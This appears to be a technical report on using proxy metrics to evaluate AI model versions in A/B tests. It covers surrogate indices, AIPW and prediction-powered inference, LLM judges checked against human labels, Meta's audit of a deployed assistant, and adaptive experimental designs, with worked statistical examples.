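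In simulations that Provenzano based on Zalando's data, the uncorrected method put 82% of pairs of proxies in the right order, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction. The uncorrected method's advantage depends on the better proxies also having more shared error, which was broadly true at Zalando but would not be in the example of clicks and purchases. Zalando's archive was also very noisy, with only about 10% of the variation in measured effects on the outcome coming from real differences between treatments.

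Provenzano also measured how much better a proxy looks when it is evaluated on the same customers used to make the decision. The apparent payoff from using the uncorrected ranking was 0.249 when the decision and its result came from separate customers, and 0.562 when both came from the same customers. The 95% agreement at Zalando should also be inflated, though not necessarily by the same amount, because Netflix's experiments and outcomes differ from Zalando's.

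Even without noise, companies face a trade-off between how sensitive a proxy is to changes and how well it tracks the long-term outcome. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. The most sensitive metrics tended to track the long-term outcome worst, while the short-term value of the outcome itself tracked it best but was the least sensitive. By combining metrics, Zito and colleagues found proxies that were eight times as sensitive as the outcome and consistently moved in the same direction. They consider it reasonable to treat the experiments as draws from one population because most of them test minor tweaks to the same algorithm. That assumption may fit AI assistants less well, because replacing the model behind an assistant is often a much bigger change.

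### How much weight to give the proxy

In some tests, the outcome arrives in time but is too noisy to settle the question. The company then has both measurements, and they may disagree. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, derives a rule for combining them. The tester adds the estimated effect on the proxy, with weight *a*, to the estimated effect on the outcome, with weight 1 − *a*, and launches if the sum is significantly above zero. Chou chooses the weights that give the largest expected gain in the outcome. For sufficiently large experiments they are approximately

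$$\begin{pmatrix} a \\ 1-a \end{pmatrix} \propto \left(\Sigma + (1+z^2)\,\frac{2\,\Omega}{n}\right)^{-1}\Gamma.$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the true effects across past experiments, and Γ is the column of Σ for the outcome. Ω is the covariance matrix of the measurements across individual users, *n* is the number of users per arm, and *z* is the number of standard errors the tester requires for a launch. The term with Ω penalises noisy measurements. As *n* grows, this term disappears and all the weight moves to the outcome.

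Chou's simulations use

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.08 \\ 0.08 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Omega = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 8 \\ 8 & 16 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z = 1.645,$$

with the proxy first and the outcome second. The true effects on the two have a correlation of 0.8. With 10,000 users per arm, the matrix in the brackets is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.0185 & 0.0859 \\ 0.0859 & 0.0219 \end{pmatrix}.$$

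Multiplying its inverse by Γ = (0.08, 0.01) gives weights in the ratio 0.00089 to 0.00331, so the proxy's weight is 0.21. With 100,000 users per arm the ratio is 0.000089 to 0.00357, and the proxy's weight falls to 0.02.

Although the proxy's weight is only 0.21 at 10,000 users, it contributes 2.7 times as much variation to the sum as the outcome does, because the true effects on the proxy vary ten times as much. The proxy's larger contribution makes sense at this sample size, since a typical effect on the proxy is 14 times its standard error, while a typical effect on the outcome is less than twice its standard error. At 100,000 users, the outcome contributes about four times as much as the proxy.

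The simulations also show that a company relying on the proxy alone risks launching changes that have no effect on the outcome. Such a change will usually have some effect on the proxy, because the correlation is only 0.8, and a larger experiment is more likely to detect that effect. Under Chou's assumptions, the chance of launching such a change works out at about 28% with 1,000 users per arm and 42% with 10,000, and it approaches 50% as the experiment grows. If the company judges by the outcome alone, the chance stays at 5% whatever the size of the experiment.

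Chou applied the rule to 15 Netflix tests with 50 treatment arms, using clicks as the proxy and plays as the outcome. Effects on clicks were significant in about 60% of arms and effects on plays in about 25%. At the median size of 5 million users per arm, the best weights were 52% on clicks and 48% on plays. Below about 2 million users, all the weight went to clicks, and at 25 million, about 90% went to plays. To check that shared noise was not producing the relationship, Chou split each experiment's users and found little difference.

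The rule needs an outcome that arrives during the test, so it doesn't work for three-month retention in a one-week test. It also takes Σ from past experiments, so the weight on the proxy will be wrong if a new model version changes the relation between proxy and outcome, though the proxy will have little influence in a large enough experiment.

### Meta's audit of a deployed assistant

The most detailed evidence from a deployed AI assistant comes from the September 2026 audit at Meta by Li and colleagues. It covers 489 comparisons of a candidate with its control, drawn from 27 A/B tests. Some candidates were different models or training checkpoints, and others were the same model with a different system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its assistant).

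Li and colleagues used an offline score from a classifier as the proxy. They trained the classifier on logged conversations to predict whether a user would come back for a new session within six hours. The candidate and the control each answered the same 4,832 prompts from past conversations, and the classifier scored the answers. The raw score is the difference between the two average scores. The outcome is the difference in engagement between the two arms over seven days of a live test.

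Li and colleagues also built a composite score, a weighted sum of four features. These include the raw score and a term for model tier, which records only whether the candidate's capability class is higher than, lower than or equal to its control's. They fitted the weights on earlier experiments and then froze them. The earlier record covers 14 experiments with 286 comparisons and includes data used in development. The next five experiments, with 90 comparisons, are the discovery cohort, and the eight after that, with 113, are the replication cohort.

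A score counts as a prediction when its uncertainty interval lies entirely above or below zero. The prediction is correct if the live test finds a significant effect in the same direction. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, recall is the share of significant effects that are correctly predicted, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. On the replication cohort, the composite gave 75 predictions, of which 58 were correct, and there were 68 significant effects. Its F1 was 2 × 58 / (75 + 68), or 81.1%. The raw score correctly predicted 24 of the effects, for an F1 of 34.3%. It also predicted the wrong direction 31 times, which the composite never did.

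Nearly all of this difference came from comparisons between models of different tiers:

| Comparisons | Number | Raw score: right / wrong direction | Composite: right / wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, different tiers | 75 | 57 / 6 | 72 / 0 |
| Earlier, same tier | 211 | 84 / 2 | 83 / 2 |
| Discovery, different tiers | 22 | 0 / 22 | 22 / 0 |
| Discovery, same tier | 68 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
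| Replication, different tiers | 35 | 1 / 31 | 33 / 0 |
| Replication, same tier | 78 | 23 / 0 | 25 / 0 |

In the discovery cohort, all 22 comparisons across tiers showed a significant effect on engagement, and the raw score had the wrong sign in every one. The classifier scored the candidates' answers higher than the controls', but users engaged less with the candidates. The composite had the correct sign in all 22, but when Li and colleagues removed the tier term, all 22 signs were wrong again.

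The raw score's F1 fell from 75.8% on the 286 earlier comparisons to zero on the next 90. The earlier F1 gave little warning of this drop, but the earlier errors across tiers did show a pattern. All six wrong calls in those tests came from the eight comparisons with the highest raw scores. In the discovery cohort, every comparison across tiers had a score in that high range, so a failure that had affected only a small part of the earlier data affected all of them.

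Meta computed every offline prediction before the corresponding live test, which is a strength of the audit. But Li and colleagues decided to separate the results by tier only after they knew the outcomes. The comparisons are also far from independent. The 22 failures came from five experiments, in which several candidates could share a control group, and one experiment supplied 36 of the 113 replication comparisons. When Li and colleagues resampled whole experiments, the composite's F1 on the replication cohort ranged from 61% to 93%.

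For comparisons within a tier, the composite had an F1 of 66.7% and the raw score 63.0%, a difference too small to be sure that the composite is better. This matters because Meta uses the composite mainly to choose among training checkpoints and system prompts, which usually belong to the same tier. The composite does seem better than the alternatives. On 157 comparisons for which other scores were available, a version of it reached 72.4%, while the best of five other offline evaluators in use at Meta reached 46.7%.

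The classifier also improves the predictions. On four of the earlier experiments, the tier term alone reached an F1 of 48.2%, the classifier alone 63.9%, and the two together 77.7%. Li and colleagues also tried having a simulated user continue each conversation. On one set of 130 comparisons, three extra turns raised the F1 from 68.2% to 81.9%, but on a broader set the gain was smaller and uncertain.

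### What past experiments can correct

The audit shows that the relation between proxy and outcome can reverse between classes of model even when nobody has trained a model on the proxy. Li and colleagues state that the classifier was not an objective for training the assistant, yet the candidates that scored higher on it did worse. The models may still have learned from related user signals. A company that avoids training on its proxy therefore removes one cause of failure, but not all of them.

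This evidence is about an offline score, but most proxies in an A/B test come from people who have used the new version. A return visit within a week is closer to three-month retention than a classifier's prediction is to seven-day engagement, so the relation between return visits and retention may be more stable. Li and colleagues point out that seven-day engagement is itself only a proxy for benefit to the user.

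The other lesson is that past experiments can correct only for the kinds of differences they contain. The tier term worked because Meta had already run tests across tiers, including a few in which the raw score failed, and had recorded each model's tier. If Meta had run only same-tier tests, it could not have estimated the correction. The tier term also can't correct for differences it doesn't record, such as a new style of answer within the same tier.

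The experts in the industry review reached a similar conclusion from older products. They generally agreed that a surrogate index works well only among experiments of the same class, so an index learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading for changes to ranking. One participant described a team that finds that engagement on day 7 correlates with engagement on day 60, then sends users a notification every seven days. The notifications raise engagement on day 7, but the reason it used to predict engagement on day 60 no longer applies.

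An archive also tends to lack long-term results from the experiments that would be most informative about failure, because teams usually stop a test early when the results are clearly bad. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies must therefore assume that a proxy predicts harm as well as it predicts benefit. They also warn that some new effects will fall far outside the range of the old ones, where the archive gives no evidence of how the proxy behaves. A company testing its first model of a new kind can learn how the proxy relates to the outcome for that model only by measuring the outcome for some of the model's users.

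## How can an experiment use a proxy without trusting it?

Once a company has measured the outcome for some of the new version's users, it can use the proxy for the rest without assuming that the proxy and the outcome are related in the same way under both versions. The standard method is augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW). The company predicts the outcome for every user in an arm, then corrects the average prediction using the users whose outcome it has measured (the labelled sample). Kallus and Mao (2020) use proxies this way, to supplement the outcome rather than replace it as the surrogate index does, in *On the Role of Surrogates in the Efficient Estimation of Treatment Effects*.

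### Predict, then correct

Take one arm with *N* users. The company chooses the labelled sample by lottery, giving user *i* a known probability $r_i$ of selection. Let $R_i$ be 1 if it measures that user's outcome and 0 if it doesn't. The AIPW estimate of the arm's average outcome is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat m(S_i, X_i) + \frac{R_i}{r_i}\big(Y_i - \hat m(S_i, X_i)\big)\right].$$

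The second term is zero for users without a label. For a labelled user, it is the prediction error divided by the user's probability of being labelled, so if the company labels one user in ten, each error is multiplied by ten.

Suppose 1,000 people use the friendlier version, which raised thumbs-ups from 50% to 60% but left the share of users who benefit at 50%. Using the link between thumbs-ups and benefit in older versions, the company predicts a 60% chance of benefit for the 600 who give a thumbs-up and 40% for the others, an average of 52%. It then measures benefit for 100 users drawn at random. If this sample matches the arm exactly, its predictions add up to 52, but only 50 of the users have benefited, so the errors sum to −2. Dividing by 0.1, the fraction of users sampled, gives −20. Spread over 1,000 users, that lowers the estimate by 2 points, to the correct 50%. The surrogate index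 uses only the predictions, so it would have stayed at 52%.

A real sample of 100 would not be a perfect miniature, and its random error would be about 5 points. But the estimate is right on average, and the reason is simple. The lottery ignores everything about the user except what the company used to set $r_i$, so *R*/*r* averages to 1 among users with any given proxy, traits and outcome. Therefore

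$$E\left[\hat m + \frac{R}{r}(Y - \hat m)\right] = E[\hat m] + E[Y - \hat m] = E[Y].$$

The prediction cancels out of the estimate, however bad it is. If the company predicted a 90% chance of benefit for everyone but only 50% of the labelled users benefited, the prediction errors for those users would average −40 points, and correcting for them would bring the estimate back to 50%.

This argument assumes that the company did not fit the prediction to the same outcomes it uses for the correction. A flexible model can partly memorise those outcomes, which makes its errors look too small. Kallus and Mao avoid this by cross-fitting. They split the users into several groups and predict each group's outcomes with a model fitted on the other groups.

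To estimate the new version's effect, the company calculates $\hat\theta$ for each arm and takes the difference. It corrects each arm with that arm's own labelled users, so the estimate allows for a link shift, a difference between the arms' links caused by the new version. Kallus and Mao also fit a separate prediction in each arm. With a shared prediction, the estimate would still be right on average, but after a link shift the prediction would fit at least one arm poorly, and its larger errors would make the correction noisier.

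### When the company doesn't know the probabilities

With a lottery, the company knows each user's probability of selection. If users decide for themselves whether to answer a survey, it has to estimate those probabilities. Write $\hat r$ for the estimate, *r* for the true probability and *m* for the arm's true link. For a given prediction and a given $\hat r$, the bias in the arm's average is

$$E\left[\left(\frac{r}{\hat r} - 1\right)\big(m - \hat m\big)\right].$$

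Because the two errors multiply, the bias is zero if either the probabilities or the predictions are right, a property called double robustness. The bias is also small when both are slightly wrong. If the true probabilities are 10% higher than the estimates and the predictions are 5 points too low, the bias is half a point. Kallus and Mao prove a version of this for the full treatment effect, where the company may also have to estimate each user's probability of getting the new version.

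All of this requires the outcome to be missing at random, which means that among users of the same version with the same traits and proxies, those with a measured outcome must have the same distribution of outcomes as those without. Picking the users to measure by lottery guarantees this, but a survey does not, because users decide whether to answer.

The random selection doesn't have to give everyone the same chance. Kallus and Mao mention studies of smoking in which everyone reports their own habits and a laboratory tests some people's saliva. If the researchers suspect that many self-described non-smokers are misreporting, they can test more of them. Similarly, a company could have doctors read 20% of the medical chats that got a thumbs-down and 5% of the others, then multiply the prediction errors by 5 and 20 respectively. But every kind of user needs some chance of selection. If doctors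 never read unrated chats, the company can't use their judgments to correct its predictions for those chats. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because a few users with very large weights can then dominate the estimate.

### How many labels a proxy saves

The correction removes bias however good or bad the proxy is, so a better proxy only makes the estimate more precise. To calculate the gain in precision, suppose every user has the same probability *r* of selection and the prediction equals the arm's true link. Let σ² be the outcome's variance and ρ the correlation between prediction and outcome within the arm. Then the predictions have variance ρ²σ², and the errors have variance (1 − ρ²)σ² and are uncorrelated with the predictions.

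The average of *N* predictions has variance ρ²σ²/*N*. A weighted error *R*(*Y* − *m*)/*r* is zero with probability 1 − *r* and is otherwise 1/*r* times the ordinary error, so its variance is *r* × (1/*r*²) × (1 − ρ²)σ², or (1 − ρ²)σ²/*r*. Adding the two parts gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[\rho^2 + \frac{1-\rho^2}{r}\right].$$

If the company ignored the proxy and averaged the outcomes of its *rN* labelled users, the variance would be σ²/(*rN*). Dividing the variance with the proxy by this variance gives 1 − (1 − *r*)ρ². The table shows this ratio when the company labels 10% of users, and its limit as *r* approaches zero, when unlabelled users far outnumber labelled ones.

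| Correlation ρ | Variance relative to labels alone, *r* = 0.1 | With unlimited unlabelled users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

The share of labels saved grows with the square of the correlation between the proxy and the outcome, so a mediocre proxy saves very few. At a correlation of 0.3, the company can do without about one label in twelve.

Adding unlabelled users doesn't help much once they far outnumber the labelled ones. In the limit, the variance is (1 − ρ²)σ² divided by the number of labelled users, and only more labels or a better prediction can reduce it. Kallus and Mao also find that a proxy adds nothing if the company records it only for users whose outcome it already knows. The proxy helps only to the extent that it improves on a prediction from background traits alone. If traits alone give a correlation of 0.5 and adding first-week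 visits raises it to 0.6, the visits reduce the number of labels needed by about 15%.

### What the surrogacy assumption buys

In the running example, a new version raises thumbs-ups by 10 points and benefit by 2. Thumbs-ups are a weak proxy here, explaining only 4% of the variance in benefit (a correlation of 0.2). The table compares what each kind of test needs to reach the usual 80% power.

| Test | Users per arm with a proxy | Users per arm with an outcome |
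|---|---|---|
| Rise in thumbs-ups | 392 | none |
| Surrogate index, link already known | 392 | none |
| Outcome alone | none | 9,800 |
| AIPW, 10% labelled | 94,500 | 9,450 |
| AIPW, unlimited unlabelled users | unlimited | 9,400 |

With a yes-or-no proxy, the surrogate index is the same measurement as the thumbs-up rate on a different scale, so it needs only as many users as a test on thumbs-ups. AIPW uses the same proxy but saves only about 400 of the 9,800 labels, so almost all of the index's speed comes from the surrogacy assumption. Without that assumption, the company has to learn from the test whether users who give the same rating benefit equally under both versions, which takes nearly as many outcomes as measuring the effect on benefit directly. AIPW could work with 392 labelled users per arm only if its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the outcome.

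Better predictions are still useful when each label takes a doctor's time. If a language model read each chat and its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with benefit, the experiment would need half as many labels, or 5,000 per arm.

AIPW is less useful when the outcome takes a long time to observe but is free to record. To learn three-month retention for a labelled sample, the company has to wait three months, and by then its logs contain retention for everyone who joined when the sample did. The proxy then helps only with users who joined the test too recently to have an outcome.

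The harm from a wrong surrogacy assumption can far outweigh the expense of collecting labels. Kallus and Mao give the example of three heart drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, that American regulators approved because they suppressed irregular heartbeats. Later trials found that the drugs increased mortality, and one estimate put the toll in the United States at 50,000 deaths. A company choosing between two tones of voice for its assistant risks much less and might reasonably accept the assumption, but the labels seem worth paying for when a model gives medical advice.

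Kallus and Mao also compared AIPW with the surrogate index on the Riverside job-training experiment, where Athey and colleagues' index had come close to the true effect. This time the outcome was earnings in the 36th quarter. Kallus and Mao kept it for a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the 5,445 participants, hid it for the rest, and used earnings from the first 8 to 32 quarters as proxies. Over 120 repetitions, AIPW had very little bias, while the index was badly biased in every setting, even with 32 quarters of proxies.

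Kallus and Mao chose the labelled participants at random from the same experiment, so comparability held by design. They attribute the bias to a failure of surrogacy. That seems right, since a version of the index designed to tolerate some errors in its fitted models was also biased. Athey and colleagues had an easier target because their nine-year average overlapped with the proxies, while earnings in the 36th quarter do not. An index can evidently work for one long-term outcome and fail for another in the same experiment.

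### Letting a language model make the prediction

Since 2023, machine-learning researchers have developed the same idea under the name prediction-powered inference. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed it as a way to use any existing model's predictions in statistical estimates without knowing how the model works. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2025) shows that prediction-powered inference is a form of AIPW with a known, constant probability of labelling, and traces the approach to 1994 work on missing data.

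Ji and colleagues point out that, unlike an ordinary proxy, a model's prediction of whether a user benefited from a chat gives the company no information that wasn't already in the chat. But the model has learned patterns from far more text than the company could label, so the company doesn't have to discover those patterns from a few thousand outcomes. The prediction is also never missing, whereas many users never give a rating.

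Prediction-powered inference usually includes a dial, λ, for how much to rely on the model. With *L* labelled users, *U* unlabelled users and a model's prediction $f_i$ for each, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} f_i + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{labelled}}\big(Y_i - \lambda f_i\big).$$

At λ = 0, this estimate is the average of the labelled outcomes. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, but a bad choice can make it noisier than an estimate without the proxy. Suppose the company uses the raw thumbs-up as its prediction, counting 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise, with λ = 1. Under the old version, rating and benefit disagree for 40% of users, so the prediction errors have a variance of 0.40, while benefit itself has a variance of 0.25. The company would need about 15,700 labels per arm instead of 9,800.

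The value of λ that minimises the variance is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y, f)}{(1 + L/U)\operatorname{Var}(f)}.$$

In this example it is 0.2 when unlabelled users are plentiful, equal to the 20-point gap in benefit between users who give a thumbs-up and the rest. With that value, the company regains its 4% saving. Ji and colleagues recommend a more flexible version of this step, which they call recalibration. The company uses its labelled users to estimate the average outcome for each prediction, then replaces the raw prediction with that average.

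### Checking automatic judges against people

Researchers who evaluate language models have adopted these methods because they often use one model to grade another's answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a model judges a large set of answers and people label a small subset to measure the judge's errors.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the approach on six sets of translations from an annual machine-translation competition. People had scored every translation, so Gao and colleagues could treat the average difference between two systems' human scores as the truth. They then hid most of the human scores, leaving 20 to 200 inputs with human scores and 800 with only automatic scores. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting.

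One automatic judge, GEMBA, uses a language model to score each translation. Confidence intervals from its scores alone were very narrow, but only about 30% of them contained the true difference, instead of the intended 95%, so a company that relied on them would have been far too certain of its results. After the correction with human labels, close to 95% of the intervals contained the true difference, and they were still narrower than those from the human scores alone.

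Gao and colleagues also derive the rule that the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation, so even a judge that tends to prefer what people dislike can save labels. *SLOACI* (Fan, Wang and Wei, 2025), which uses AIPW in experiments that change their assignment probabilities, similarly requires only some correlation between proxy and outcome. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) warns that an AI model can predict a clinical outcome well without being a valid surrogate for it, but good prediction is enough for AIPW.

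The translation results are somewhat better than a company should expect from an A/B test, because in most of the experiments both systems translated the same sentences, so differences in difficulty cancelled out. In an A/B test, each user gets only one version. Gao and colleagues calculated that using separate inputs for each system raised the variance by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset. A company can recover some of the lost precision by running past prompts through both versions and having people compare the answers, but this can't show which version users will return to. The usual significance test can also give too many false alarms when there are few labels, and Gao and colleagues propose a permutation test for such cases.

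### Outcomes that are missing for a reason

The correction works only with outcomes from the new version's own users. Suppose a company has doctors check an automatic judge on the current model, finds that it scores answers 5 points too high, and subtracts 5 points from every later model's score. If the new model's style leads the judge to score it 8 points too high, 3 points of error remain, and the company can't detect them because it has no labels for the new model. By reusing the old correction, the company again assumes that the link between proxy and outcome is the same for both versions. Old labels can still help to fit the prediction. But because the correction needs outcomes from the new version's users, the company can't use AIPW to detect a harmful version before giving it to anyone.

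The experiment also has to get answers from the people it selects. Ji and colleagues note that ordinary proxies can go missing through non-response and dropout, and the same happens to outcomes. Suppose half of users benefit under either version, and the company measures this with a survey. In the current version's arm, 30% of those who benefited answer and 20% of the others do, so 60% of respondents report a benefit. If the response rates were the same in both arms, most of the error would cancel when the company subtracted one arm's result from the other's. But suppose the new version irritates the people it fails, and only 15% of them answer. Then 67% of its respondents report a benefit, and it appears to be nearly 7 points better even though it benefits no more users.

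AIPW would barely help. If half of each arm gives a thumbs-up, with the usual benefit rates of 60% for those users and 40% for the rest, adjusting for the rating reduces the false gain only from 6.7 to 6.5 points. Double robustness doesn't help because whether people answer depends on whether they benefited, which the company doesn't know for those who didn't answer. The problem is worst for surveys of benefit and largely doesn't affect retention, since the logs still show when a user has left without a word.

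A company can do better by drawing a small random sample and following up with everyone in it, using reminders and payment if needed. A few people will still refuse. If 10% of the sample in each arm never answers and the company assumes nothing about them, the results are compatible with a range of effects on benefit that spans 20 percentage points, ten times the gain the company set out to detect.

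## How do adaptive experiments use proxies, and how much time do they save?

In an adaptive experiment, the company can use the proxy while the test is still running to decide how many new users each version gets or whether to stop a version. It can also use the proxy to make the final estimate more precise. A misleading proxy does more damage in some of these uses than in others.

Suppose a candid version of an assistant gets fewer thumbs-ups than the current one but benefits more users. If the company sets the assignment probabilities by thumbs-ups, most new users will get the current version. Fewer people will benefit, and the estimate of the candid version's benefit will be noisier. But as long as some users still get the candid version, and the company knows how likely each of them was to get it, it can eventually learn from their outcomes that the candid version is better. If the company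 stops the candid version because of its ratings, it will have no outcomes from new users with which to correct the mistake.

Stopping can also save far more time than changing the assignment probabilities. In the case study below, changing the probabilities saved almost nothing by itself, and adding proxies reduced the number of participants needed by 2–7%. In simulated cancer trials, using an early measurement to drop ineffective treatments ended the trials after about a fifth of the planned data had been collected.

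### Why a plain average goes wrong

Adaptive assignment biases ordinary averages even without a proxy. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a test whose second half assigns more participants to whichever arm did better in the first. In a small version of this test, a company compares two model versions that each benefit 50% of users. It splits its first 200 users equally between them, then sends 90% of the next 200 to the version that is ahead.

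Suppose a version's true rate of benefit is 50%. If it benefits 53 of its first 100 users and takes the lead, it gets 180 more users, of whom about 90 benefit. Its average is then 143 out of 280, or 51.1%. If it benefits only 47 of the first 100 and falls behind, it gets 20 more users, of whom about 10 benefit, and its average is 57 out of 120, or 47.5%. The later users dilute good luck much more than bad luck, so although the two cases are equally likely, the mean of their averages is 49.3% instead of 50%.

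Both versions' averages are too low by the same amount here, so the estimated difference between them is still right on average. When one version is worse, its average is usually too low by more than the other's, so the test overestimates the better version's lead.

To remove the bias, the company records the probability of assigning each user the version they receive when they arrive, then divides their outcome by that probability. Outcomes from the first half count 1/0.5 = 2 times. In the second half, they count 1/0.9 times for the leading version and 1/0.1 = 10 times for the other. The lucky version then scores (53 × 2 + 90/0.9)/400 = 51.5% and the unlucky one (47 × 2 + 10/0.1)/400 = 48.5%, which average to the correct 50%.

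Adding a prediction gives an adaptive form of AIPW. For one version, let $A_t$ be 1 if user *t* gets it and 0 otherwise, and let $e_t$ be the recorded probability of getting it. The user's score is

$$\Gamma_t = \hat m_t + \frac{A_t}{e_t}\,(Y_t - \hat m_t),$$

and the estimate is the average score of everyone in the test. The prediction $\hat m_t$ can use the user's background traits but not the user's rating, which exists only for the version that the user got. The rating helps when the company hasn't measured everyone's outcome. It then replaces $Y_t$ with a prediction from the rating, corrected by the labelled users' errors as in a fixed test. The weights multiply, so an error from a user with a 10% chance of getting the version and a 10% chance of being labelled counts 100 times.

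### Each user as a fair bet

The company has to fit the prediction for each user on earlier users only. When user *t* arrives, $e_t$ and $\hat m_t$ are then already fixed, and the lottery that assigns this user is new. Whatever happened before, $A_t/e_t$ averages to 1, so

$$E[\Gamma_t \mid \text{past}] = \hat m_t + (Q - \hat m_t) = Q,$$

where *Q* is the version's true average outcome. The argument fails if user *t*'s own outcome helped to fit the prediction.

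The difference between a score and *Q* is like a gambler's winnings on a fair bet, where the gambler can't expect a profit even if he sets each stake after studying all the earlier results. Mathematicians call the running total of such bets a martingale. The totals of many fair bets follow a bell curve, which justifies the usual 1.96 standard errors, but only if the total variance of the bets is about the same in every run of the experiment.

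Adaptive assignment can violate this condition. The variance of a score is roughly the outcome's variance divided by $e_t$, so the estimate is precise in runs where the version takes an early lead and imprecise in runs where it falls behind. Across all runs, extreme errors are therefore more common than under a normal distribution. Hadad and colleagues point out that this can happen even if no assignment probability drops below a fixed floor. The floor limits the variance, but it doesn't make the usual confidence interval valid.

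One solution is to weight each user's score in proportion to $\sqrt{e_t}$, where $e_t$ is the probability that the user was assigned the version being measured. Every user then contributes the same variance, and the total variance no longer depends on which version happened to do well early. A user who arrived when the version had a 10% chance of being assigned counts a third as much as one who arrived when it had a 90% chance. The weighting adds a small bias, which disappears as the test grows.

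In simulations with three arms and 100,000 users, the worst arm sometimes got only about 50 users, but intervals from the weighted method still contained the true value about as often as they should. Plain averages often had smaller errors, but their intervals missed the true value far too often when the arms were equal or nearly equal.

Fifty users would not be enough if the outcome were rare. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* reports that, in a sample of 30,000 people from an advertising dataset, 95% intervals contained the true effect only 85% of the time because the labelled control arm had so few purchases. The paper recommends counting labelled events in each arm rather than users. This matters especially for a version that has been assigned few users because of its proxy results.

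Hadad and colleagues also assume that the mix of users stays the same during the test, although an assistant's weekend users may differ from its weekday users. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) studies the same estimator as an estimate of the average for the people who took part, so later users needn't resemble earlier ones.

The problem returns when outcomes are slow, because only the early users have outcomes when the company decides. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* finds that reweighting can correct for a change in the mix of users but not for a change in the effect. In one scenario where the effect changed, every method tested was wrong by about a third of the effect.

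### Looking at the results at any time

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid at one planned moment. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $(L_t, U_t)$, one after each user, with

$$\Pr(L_t \le \tau \le U_t \text{ for every } t) \ge 0.95.$$

The company can check the results as often as it likes and stop as soon as zero falls outside the interval.

Fan and colleagues give two versions for adaptive AIPW. One relies on a large-sample approximation. With $\hat\tau_t$ the estimated effect after *t* users, $\hat\sigma^2$ the variance of the users' scores for the effect and α = 0.05, it is

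$$\hat\tau_t \pm \sqrt{\frac{t\hat\sigma^2c^2+1}{t^2c^2}\,\log\!\left(\frac{t\hat\sigma^2c^2+1}{\alpha^2}\right)}.$$

The constant *c* sets the point in the test at which the interval is narrowest relative to an ordinary one. Even at that point, the interval extends 3.04 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. The company would need 2.4 times as many users to get an interval as narrow as the ordinary one, though it could stop much earlier if the effect were large. A company that is willing to check results only once a week can use a group sequential test, which needs far fewer extra users.

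The approximation is poor in small samples, so the company shouldn't start checking the results too early. The other version is valid from the first user, but it requires an outcome with known limits, such as a yes-or-no benefit, and its intervals are generally wider.

### Splitting users to get the most precise estimate

Fan and colleagues built these sequences for SLOACI, their method for using proxies to decide how to split users between two arms. SLOACI is designed to estimate the effect as precisely as possible, rather than to give more users the better version. It uses Neyman allocation, which sends more users to the arm with more variable outcomes, but bases the split only on the variation that the proxy can't predict.

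In each arm *z*, the model is

$$Y(z) = m_z(X) + \gamma_z S(z) + \varepsilon(z).$$

Background traits can affect the outcome in any smooth way, and the proxy affects it along a straight line. Among users with the same traits, let $\sigma_z$ be the standard deviation of the outcome and $\rho_z$ its correlation with the proxy. The part that the proxy can't predict then has standard deviation $v_z = \sigma_z\sqrt{1-\rho_z^2}$. If a share π of users gets the new version, the variance of the estimated effect, multiplied by the number of users, can't fall below

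$$\frac{v_1^2}{\pi} + \frac{v_0^2}{1-\pi} + V_\tau,$$

where $V_\tau$ is the variance of the predicted effect from one user to another. The best share is

$$\pi^* = \frac{v_1}{v_1+v_0}.$$

Suppose the outcome has a variance of 1 in both arms, there are no background traits, and the proxy's correlation with the outcome is 0.8 under the new version and 0 under the current one. Then $v_1$ = 0.6 and $v_0$ = 1, and the new version should get 0.6/1.6 = 37.5% of users. Predictions for the new version have a variance of 0.8² = 0.64, and those for the current version don't vary, so $V_\tau$ = 0.64.

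| Design | Lowest possible variance × number of users |
|---|---|
| No proxies, equal split | 4.00 |
| Proxies, equal split | 0.36/0.5 + 1/0.5 + 0.64 = 3.36 |
| Proxies, best split | (0.6 + 1)² + 0.64 = 3.20 |

The proxies reduce the number of users needed by 16% with an equal split and by 20% with the best split. Prediction therefore accounts for four-fifths of the reduction, even though this case favours changing the split because the proxy works well in one arm and not at all in the other. In the running thumbs-up example, the part of the benefit that the rating can't predict has the same variance under both versions, so the best split is 50–50 and adapting it gives no further reduction.

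SLOACI first alternates between the arms. It then re-estimates $v_1$ and $v_0$ after every user and updates the split, within limits that widen as the test goes on. With the case study's settings, the new arm's share stays between 16% and 84% at user 100, and between 5% and 95% at user 10,000. The final estimate uses adaptive AIPW.

Fan and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased even if the proxies are poor or the model is wrong, as long as assignment is random, one user's outcome doesn't depend on another's version, and every user comes from the same population. If the model is right, the variance also approaches the lower bound as the test grows. They measure how quickly this happens using the regret, defined here as the total excess variance compared with a design that used the best split and the true predictions from the start. With *T* users and *d* background traits, and a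 standard assumption about how smoothly those traits affect the outcome, the regret grows roughly as $T^{d/(2+d)}$. For three traits, ten times as many users means about four times the regret, so the excess per user falls by 60%. It would fall more slowly if the model treated the proxy as a fourth trait instead of fitting a straight line to it.

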